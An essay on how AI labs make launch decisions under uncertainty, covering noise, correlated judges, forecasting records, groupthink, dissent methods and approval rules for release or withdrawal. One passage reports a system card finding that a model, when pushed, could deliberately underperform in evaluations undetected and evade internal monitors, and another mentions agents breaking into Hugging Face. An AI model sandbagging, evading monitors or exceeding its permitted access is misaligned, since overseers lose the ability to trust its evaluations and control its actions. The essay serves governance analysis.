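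When one trial met its main scientific goal and another didn't, the same scientists' forecasts still favoured the successful one about 77 per cent of the time. A manager could therefore take seriously how a lab's own engineers rank projects but distrust the dates they give, such as a promise that a safeguard will be ready by June.

Noise gets less attention than bias, but it is easier to measure because nobody needs to know the right answer. An organisation can give several people the same case, keep them apart and compare their conclusions. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe such a "noise audit" at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. If one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another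 might set it at $16,700. The company had not noticed this for years, because normally only one underwriter sees each customer.

*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) found that intelligence agencies also put heavy emphasis on cognitive biases and almost none on noise. Even quality control can be noisy. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study in which Marcoci and colleagues asked people to rate intelligence reports against the official US standards. Single raters were unreliable, and it took groups of three or more to produce a dependable rating.

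A lab could run a noise audit in an afternoon by giving ten evaluators the same transcripts of a model's behaviour and asking each, separately, whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If four say yes and six say no, the lab's official answer on any real model depends largely on who evaluates it.

### Why ten judges can count as two

Averaging several estimates reduces noise, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of *n* judges has errors with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is *ns*² for the judges individually, plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² for all the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

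*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With ten judges and *s* = 10 points, the standard error of the average is 3.2 points when *r* = 0 and 7.4 points when *r* = 0.5. The average of just two independent judges has a standard error of 7.1 points. When *r* = 0.5, adding more judges cannot bring the standard error below 7.1 points, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

Colleagues at a lab have read the same papers, use the same tests and hear the same doubts at lunch. These informal conversations may matter more than they seem to. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz (2009) studied an internal betting market at Google and found that employees who sat close together tended to make similar trades. A release committee that treats agreement among ten such colleagues as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

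The formula suggests that a lab should look for judges who err differently before it looks for more judges. An outside evaluator with a different set of tests may improve the estimate more than five additional employees would. Asking people to write down their estimates before they talk also keeps *r* from rising during the meeting. They still need to talk afterwards, because some know things the others don't.

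### The estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate on Iraq in less than three weeks. They stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and judged that it already had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either and no active nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

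An error alone does not prove that the analysis was bad, because forecasters who say 90 per cent should be wrong one time in ten. But the commission, and the Senate Intelligence Committee before it, found faults that someone could have noticed in 2002. The committee described how analysts built assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 75 per cent chance of being true, it has only a 42 per cent chance of being true, even though analysts could reasonably call each assumption "likely".

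The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports, which looked like a large body of evidence. Because they all came from one person, they were equivalent in the formula to about a hundred judges with *r* close to 1. Some CIA officers doubted the defector before the war, but nobody passed those doubts to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the account in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

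The public version of the estimate also left out uncertainty that was in the secret one. In the secret version, the agencies put Iraq's chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 tons and acknowledged that they had little specific information about it. The paper they published that month gave a figure of a few hundred tons and omitted that acknowledgement. The commission concluded that the agencies never made clear to policymakers how little good intelligence they had.

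People still disagree about whether politicians caused this. The commission found that analysts did not change their judgements under political pressure, but that they worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt about what everyone believed. Its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence. The estimate recorded one important dissent, from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

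### What has improved estimates

Failures such as the one over Iraq led US intelligence officials to look for better methods. *Individuals vs. BARD* explains that their research agency, IARPA, has sought structured techniques that would reliably produce better-reasoned reports.

Before the Iraq war, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised a well-known technique called the "analysis of competing hypotheses". Analysts draw up a grid of hypotheses and evidence, mark which evidence is inconsistent with which hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem whose answer the researchers could calculate. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements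 less consistent and less accurate.

Simple arithmetic did better than the grid. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities for a set of rival hypotheses to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61 per cent. A study of fifty people doing one artificial task cannot settle whether the grid ever helps, but agencies had taught it for years on even less evidence.

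IARPA also paid for a forecasting tournament in which university teams competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year it put the most accurate 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training, teamwork and sorting by track record each improved accuracy. The training took less than an hour, and a later analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each year.

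Conditions in the tournament were unusually favourable. The questions had clear answers that usually arrived within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* makes the same point about weather forecasters, who are well calibrated and receive constant feedback. A lab that estimates whether its model could help someone start an epidemic cannot rely on such feedback, because it hopes to avoid the event that would test its estimate.

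Professional analysts can also do well. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* contrasts this figure with much poorer results in earlier research. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. When the analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, especially on the questions that mattered most to policy. No outside forecasters answered the same questions, so it is hard to know how much of this success came from skill and how much from easy questions.

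Underconfidence can be harmful. A minister who hears that an attack is 70 per cent likely, when such attacks happen 95 per cent of the time, may wait too long to act. Mandel and Tetlock worry that blanket warnings against overconfidence push analysts to hedge everything, which makes their reports less informative. Before an agency or lab corrects its people, it needs to know whether they tend to be overconfident or underconfident, and it can find out only by recording their estimates and checking them against what happened.

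Companies have tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will meet its deadline, and the price serves as a forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with mean squared errors as much as 25 per cent lower. Google's market overestimated the chances of outcomes that were good for Google, though this bias shrank over time as experienced traders bet against it. A market could let a junior tester express doubt without confronting anybody. But its price would also reveal what the security team knows to every trader, which few AI labs would welcome.

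### The forecasts that developers owe the EU

The EU code of practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample for developers to adapt, has a section for current forecasts.

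A wide enough range is easy to get right, and a developer that fears early scrutiny has a reason to give one. Probabilities make it harder to avoid accountability, because they can be scored against what happens. Suppose a developer gives a 30 per cent chance of reaching the next tier by June 2027 and a 70 per cent chance by December, and then reaches it in October. Each forecast has a squared error of 0.09. After a few years, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for such models, could compare developers' records, but the measure does not require anyone to keep them.

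The code also lets developers use forecasts combined with those of other companies. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the digital policy project CADE, reports that in March 2026 the signatories and the European Commission discussed merging companies' estimates into a regularly updated view of the whole industry. CADE's summary of the next meeting, in July (*Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*), does not mention the idea, and by early December the group had apparently published no combined forecast.

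Developers' dates would be hard to combine because each developer defines its own tiers, so an average could mix answers to different questions. Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, arguing that developers choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nothing obliges them to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

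The AI Office also needs its own forecasts so that it can judge the ones it receives. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to study where the technology was heading. They recommended a separate foresight unit.

### How AI forecasts have fared

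In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had predicted, more boldly than most, that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. If one is solved by then, that forecast has a squared error of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible score.

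Todd blames two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read test scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20, so low scores can climb much faster than expected.

In other reviews, forecasters did better or optimists did worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was nearly exact on FrontierMath, at 40 per cent against an actual 40.7, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, put the actual pace on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the scenario's, and later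 raised that to about 75. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

The forecasting errors in Todd's examples are highly correlated, because the same acceleration raised scores in mathematics and programming and probably boosted revenue. A dozen misses may amount to only two or three independent ones, so each should not be counted as separate evidence that people always underestimate AI. If progress slowed, the forecasts could all turn out too high.

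A lab that plans to finish its safeguards by the median forecast date for a dangerous capability accepts an even chance that the capability arrives first, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Planning for a date with only a 10 per cent chance of being too late would mean finishing the safeguards sooner, at greater expense, but the lab would at least be choosing the risk knowingly.

### AI systems as forecasters

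Labs and governments can also ask AI systems for forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Human professionals still took the top four individual places.

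de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville had written a year earlier that they couldn't compete, and now works with a company that builds them.

Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than the ten best bots had. The weaker bots made the average forecast worse, and many bots probably run on the same few language models, so they make the same mistakes, as colleagues do.

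Cheap forecasts from bots would still be useful to a release committee that now gets one number from one team. A bot can answer hundreds of small questions a week, so it soon builds a track record. But if a lab used its own newest model to estimate how dangerous that model is, it would be relying on the system whose safety is in question, and running several copies would not produce independent estimates.

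## How disagreement is used before a decision

Suppose a lab's analysts put the chance that the fault the tester found will cause serious harm at 1 per cent, and one colleague thinks it is nearer 10. The colleague may feel safe enough to say so, but the launch is nine days away, and a busy manager could thank the colleague and move on. The lab needs a way to find out whether the colleague is right. If nobody objects, it may also need a way to produce objections.

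### Groupthink

In 1971 the psychologist Irving Janis gave the name "groupthink" to what happens when a group's members want agreement so much that they stop examining their options properly. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes how Janis expanded his list of conditions that lead to groupthink. He began with four: a close-knit group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favoured option, and no methodical way of deciding. The Watergate cover-up led him to add members who think alike and high stress from outside threats, and he later added low self-esteem.

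Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and take their own morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep quiet about their doubts, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information, as a manager does by telling a worried colleague not to bother the chief executive this week.

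Janis predicted seven defects in the resulting decision. The group considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, overlooks the risks of its preferred option, and does not reconsider those it has rejected. It also searches poorly for information, pays selective attention to what it finds, and makes no plan for failure.

### Two decisions about Cuba

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. President John F. Kennedy had inherited the plan and approved it. Castro's forces won within three days and captured most of the exiles. Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis describes spending two years on that question in *Groupthink*.

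Some of the errors in the Bay of Pigs plan were easy to check. The planners assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains, which were about 80 miles away across swamps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair" chance, and the officer who wrote their evaluation later said he had meant about 30 per cent. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, objected in private memos but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and not to push any further.

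In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and Kennedy gathered many of the same people. On the first day he leaned towards an air strike. But he stayed away from some of the meetings so that members would speak more freely, and he brought in outside experts. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen questioned every argument. One subgroup wrote the case for an air strike and another the case for a blockade, and then each criticised the other's paper. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles.

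Later evidence makes the contrast less clear. Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs suggest that Kennedy judged the 1961 plan mainly by its political consequences, including how he would look if he cancelled it. His advisers' wish to preserve a friendly group seems to have mattered less than Janis thought, and the administration was under three months old. Notes left by Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, indicate that the planners expected Kennedy to send in American forces rather than let the invasion fail, though he had ruled this out. A livelier debate would have helped only if someone had asked the CIA what its plan depended on.

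The missile crisis was also a weaker example of good decision-making than it seemed. Kennedy ended it partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he told only a few of his advisers. The group did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, so the peaceful outcome was partly luck. The psychologist Clark McCauley argued that the group first agreed quickly that the United States needed a tough military response, which he counted as groupthink, and only then considered carefully what form the response should take. A release committee could do the same by assuming that there will be a launch and then carefully comparing launch dates.

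### How the theory has fared

Janis knew how his cases had ended when he chose them, so outcome bias could have affected what he saw in them. He relied on case studies, which left others to test his theory of groupthink. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, he apparently considered experiments sterile and artificial.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the most thorough study of historical cases in 1992. They rated ten government decisions by sorting statements about how each group had worked, then compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision making. Their ratings agreed with Janis on all seven of the cases he had studied. Faults in structure and procedure were strongly linked to the search for agreement, which was in turn strongly linked to the symptoms of groupthink and to defects in decision making. But they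 found no support for two other conditions Janis had proposed, a close-knit group and a stressful situation. The ratings relied on histories written by people who also knew the outcomes, so the study was still open to hindsight bias.

Groupthink theory can fit almost anything if it is applied loosely. One analyst found all eight symptoms in the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, but Tetlock and colleagues found that the decision didn't fit the pattern.

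Esser also reviewed 11 laboratory studies, which gave little support to the idea that close-knit groups are more prone to groupthink. In several, members of such groups censored themselves less. The evidence that pushy leaders limit discussion was much stronger. Groups whose leaders promoted their own solution or tried to dominate usually discussed fewer facts and options, although in one study they considered more. Procedure also mattered in some studies. For example, groups that had to reach unanimity made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

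In one study, groups that would have to account for their decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks, though a second study found similar effects only among men. In another experiment, close-knit groups under threat made poor decisions, but did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure. Having to explain a choice may make people think harder, unlike the fear of being humiliated by it, which may make them think less well.

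No experiment has tested the whole groupthink model. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables and found that researchers had adequately tested only a few. The research still supports some fairly modest practical advice. A chief executive who wants to hear objections should avoid announcing a preference early, and the group should follow a procedure that requires it to consider more than one option. Breaking up a friendly team would probably achieve little.

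### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan. The advocate looks for weak assumptions, missing evidence and neglected risks, and the planners then answer the criticism or revise the plan. Charles Schwenk found in a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments that people who received a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. Most of these experiments used students and invented business problems, so the result shows that criticism can help, but not how much it would help a board with billions of dollars at stake.

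When devil's advocacy fails, it is usually because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but his colleagues made his objection easier to ignore by giving him the role of in-house devil's advocate. *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, a 1968 essay by the former official James Thomson, describes how they encouraged him to take it. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had given his view a full hearing, and the war went on.

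In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had a devil's advocate in one of three versions of the role. The sincere dissenter led the other members to think of more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate did. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found signs that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. These studies mostly measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions, and original ideas don't always lead to a better choice.

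A real dissenter also provides information simply by objecting. Suppose 5 per cent of launches have a serious flaw, and a particular engineer objects to 60 per cent of the flawed launches and 10 per cent of the sound ones. When the engineer objects, the chance of a serious flaw rises to

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24.

A devil's advocate objects to every launch, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 5 per cent, and only the quality of the arguments can change it. This is a reason to ask who actually disagrees before appointing someone to argue against the launch. If an engineer starts objecting to everything, the fact that they object also stops being informative.

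Real dissent is harder to arrange, because a manager cannot order people to hold an opinion. But a manager can invite someone with known doubts to the meeting and ask for written views before the most senior person speaks. The worried colleague should then be able to present the 10 per cent estimate in person, rather than have someone else summarise it as "some concern".

### Competing plans and premortems

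Another method, dialectical inquiry, requires two complete plans. One team writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it. A second team writes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two debate until they agree which assumptions are sound. At a lab, one team might argue for a general release in nine days and another for giving a few vetted customers access for a month. The chief executive then has an alternative plan to choose, which a critique alone would not provide.

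The evidence that debating competing plans improves decisions is mixed. Schwenk's meta-analysis found no reliable advantage over an expert's recommendation. But in a 1986 study by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used either competing plans or a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Competing plans were best at exposing assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which matters for teams that have to keep making decisions together.

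Having two teams write competing plans can fail if both teams share the assumption that most needs questioning, or if the second team knows which plan the boss wants and writes a weak alternative.

A premortem takes much less time. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed that a team about to adopt a plan should imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down why, then they take turns reading out their reasons. This makes finding faults part of the task, so a member who names one doesn't look disloyal. It also brings out facts that only one person knows, before the discussion settles on what everybody knows.

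In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on 178 people, who assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem. Others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique, or were in a control group. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment didn't include the planned test of whether they were. The Canadian intelligence analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study tended to be underconfident, so a premortem might have made their forecasts worse. Still, the method takes perhaps half an hour, and most launch teams are probably overconfident. It typically fails when the team writes an excellent list of problems but doesn't change the launch plan. To prevent this, the team could give each serious problem an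 owner and say what evidence would be enough to delay the launch.

### Red teams and outside review

A red team plays the adversary and tries to make a plan or system fail. This produces better evidence than argument does, because it shows whether an attack succeeds. But the people who run the exercise can limit what the red team is allowed to find. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, a red force under the retired general Paul Van Riper sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper's force could do next, and he stepped aside in protest. The organisers replied that they had other concepts to test. That was a fair reason to restart the game, but it didn't justify ignoring the first result.

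AI labs use red teams to attack their models, which can produce unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI published these findings and released the model with additional monitoring. It argued that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and that the findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitors.

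A red team can attack a model without challenging the decision to launch it. Its members can report, for example, that a monitor fails in 3 of 200 runs without anyone asking them whether that failure rate is acceptable. A lab could also have people challenge the written case for release, starting with the claim that the tests would have caught the worst behaviour.

Outside review brings in people whose careers don't depend on the launch. The lab gives them access to the model and the evidence, and they reach their own conclusions. Such checks matter for research too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks in ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This was a small pilot coded by one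 person, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent, but even at that rate outside checking would not be routine.

Outside reviewers often depend on the lab for access, time and permission to publish. A reviewer with two days and a narrow question can truthfully report no problem, and the lab can then announce that independent experts found none.

### When dissent does harm

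Every round of objections takes time. Suppose one launch in 20 has a serious flaw, and a week of challenge finds 40 per cent of such flaws in time to fix them. The week then prevents harm in one launch out of 50, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay. That clearly justifies a week's delay for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but not for a small change to a chatbot's tone. When a ministry is deciding whether to warn the public, a long search for objections could delay the warning and lead to deaths.

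Disagreement can also turn personal. In 2012, Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn combined 116 studies of conflict in groups. Groups with more personal conflict tended to perform worse. Disagreement about the task had no clear overall relationship with performance, but the results were more favourable in top management teams, in studies that measured decision quality, and where task disagreement was less closely linked to personal conflict. Most of the studies were correlational, so poor performance may have caused some of the conflict. Still, they suggest that a chair should keep the argument on the monitor's failure rate and away from accusations that the safety team always panics.

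Objection does harm when it becomes a ritual. If every launch document must have a section on dissenting views, staff soon learn to fill it with routine objections. Executives then see an objection and a reply, and may become more confident in the plan without having learned anything about it. One way to check whether the process is useful is to count how often objections have changed a plan, though some plans will need no change even when the process works.

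### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a standing body that is supposed to challenge proposed decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its members as leaders from different parts of the company. The group receives a report on what a new model can do and, for a dangerous model, another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It must give its reasons, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation, so a tester who raised a concern can find out how it was handled.

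A challenge function consists of people whose job is to question a decision and who do not answer to those who want it approved. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group meets the first condition better than the second. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and chair, and the same leadership decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. The group only advises, and OpenAI specifies that leadership can act without it so that it cannot "filibuster". OpenAI also says the group should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

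OpenAI could reasonably defend these choices. Insiders understand the models, leaders are more likely to listen to people they chose, and a group that could block action by never finishing its review might also delay an urgent safety measure. But a member who thinks a launch should wait has to tell the person who decides whether to reappoint them. The framework mentions a diversity of perspectives but does not require anyone to write a rival plan or record a minority view. Its list of what OpenAI will publish about a major release does not include the group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the group objects or what happens when it does.

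*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 7 of 12 developers a score of 10 per cent or less for challenge functions. None of the 12 committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document added in May 2026, doesn't close that gap. It allows the company to seek independent opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group but doesn't require it to, and it includes no commitment about interference. It does require a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Staff would have to do something much like a premortem to write those conditions well.

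After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework and intended to involve outside organisations. In September, OpenAI called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. This documentation would give critics a specific argument to challenge, if some of them can see it before training resumes.

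It is less clear who inside OpenAI now combines the arguments about different risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate areas are responsible for the work. Specialists may well give better criticism within their own subjects. But if the cyber lead and the biology lead each find a risk just about acceptable, the head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group has to notice that the two risks together may not be.

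## Who may approve a model and who may stop it

After the worried colleague has argued for the 10 per cent estimate, someone at the lab must approve or stop the launch. Decision rights are the formal and actual power to do either. A lab can give them to one person, require several people to agree, or let any one of several act alone. Each arrangement leads to different mistakes, even when the same people review the model.

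### One signature or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", where any one unit can approve it.

Suppose two reviewers make independent mistakes, and each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If both must approve a model, a safe one passes with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If either can approve it alone, the probabilities are 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

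| Rule | Safe model approved | Unsafe model approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Either of two | 99% | 51% |
| Both of two | 81% | 9% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 22% |

Requiring a second signature cuts the chance of releasing an unsafe model by more than two-thirds, but it nearly doubles the chance of holding back a safe one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. If 5 per cent of models are unsafe, the second signature stops an unsafe release about once in 95 launches and blocks a safe one about once in 12. It is then worthwhile if an unsafe release is more than about eight times as bad as a needless delay, which is easily true for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

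Sah and Stiglitz later extended the analysis to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), asking how much consensus a committee should require. With the same reviewers as before, a committee of three that decides by majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. It still lets through more than twice as many unsafe models as two reviewers who must agree, and it needs a third review, which Sah and Stiglitz count against it.

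As with averaged estimates, the benefit of a second signature disappears if both reviewers rely on the same evidence. If they always reach the same verdict, they approve 30 per cent of unsafe models, the same share as one reviewer would alone. Adding a second reviewer may even make things worse if each reads less carefully because the other will be checking. A lab would get more from the second signature if that reviewer read the raw transcripts or heard directly from an outside evaluator.

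Requiring both reviewers to agree is the best rule for releasing a model but a bad one for withdrawing it. Each reviewer recognises an unsafe model 70 per cent of the time. If both must agree to a withdrawal, the lab withdraws only 49 per cent of unsafe models. If either can order one, it withdraws 91 per cent of unsafe models, but also 19 per cent of safe ones. A lab that fears a catastrophe more than an interruption should therefore require several people to approve a release and let any one of them pause the model.

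### Five labs making the same judgement

Even a careful lab controls only its own models. If five labs each develop an unsafe model, and each has two independent reviewers who must agree, every lab lets its model through with probability 0.09. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38.

With a single reviewer at each lab, it would be 83 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want only the common good, the action happens more often than it should when each acts on personal judgement, because it takes only one person who overestimates its value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winning bidder may be the one who most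 overestimated the item's value.

A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose releasing an AI model would do net harm of 1 unit, and each lab's estimate of the net benefit has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A lab releases the model if its estimate is above zero. One lab acting alone would release it 16 per cent of the time, but with five labs the chance that at least one releases it is 58 per cent. To reduce this to 16 per cent, every lab would have to require an estimated benefit of at least 0.8 units.

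Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity: when each member of a group can act alone, each should give some weight to what the others have concluded. If four rivals are holding back similar models, a lab could treat that as evidence that its own tests have missed something. But it would need to know why they are holding back, because a rival may be short of computing power to serve customers and have made no judgement about safety.

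The 38 per cent figure assumes that the labs make independent mistakes. But they use similar tests, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were perfectly correlated, the chance of any unsafe release would fall to 9 per cent, but whenever one lab released an unsafe model, all five would. The expected number of unsafe releases is 0.45 in both cases.

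Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people cite the curse to keep others from acting, and argues that unilateral action usually does good. The arithmetic supports this for warnings. If five labs all know of a danger and each would independently warn the public with probability 0.3, the chance of a public warning is 83 per cent. If they waited for a majority to agree, the chance would be 16 per cent. The case for conformity is much stronger for releases, because a lab can usually release a model later but cannot always undo a release.

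### Owners, challengers and auditors

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines, following a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second line supplies expertise and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, so that executives cannot easily suppress what it finds.

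In the tester's lab, the launch team would have to fix the monitoring fault or justify leaving it. A risk team outside the launch would question the 1 per cent estimate. Without estimating the risk again, auditors would check whether the risk team had seen the transcripts, whether anyone had changed the test after a bad result, and whether the person who signed the approval had the authority to do so.

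The EU code of practice asks companies to divide responsibility into four parts. Oversight belongs to the board or one of its committees, and ownership to executives such as the heads of research or product. Someone else, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring. Internal audit or outside reviewers provide assurance. Under the code's suggested arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring cannot also run research or product development, so the same person cannot sign off in both roles.

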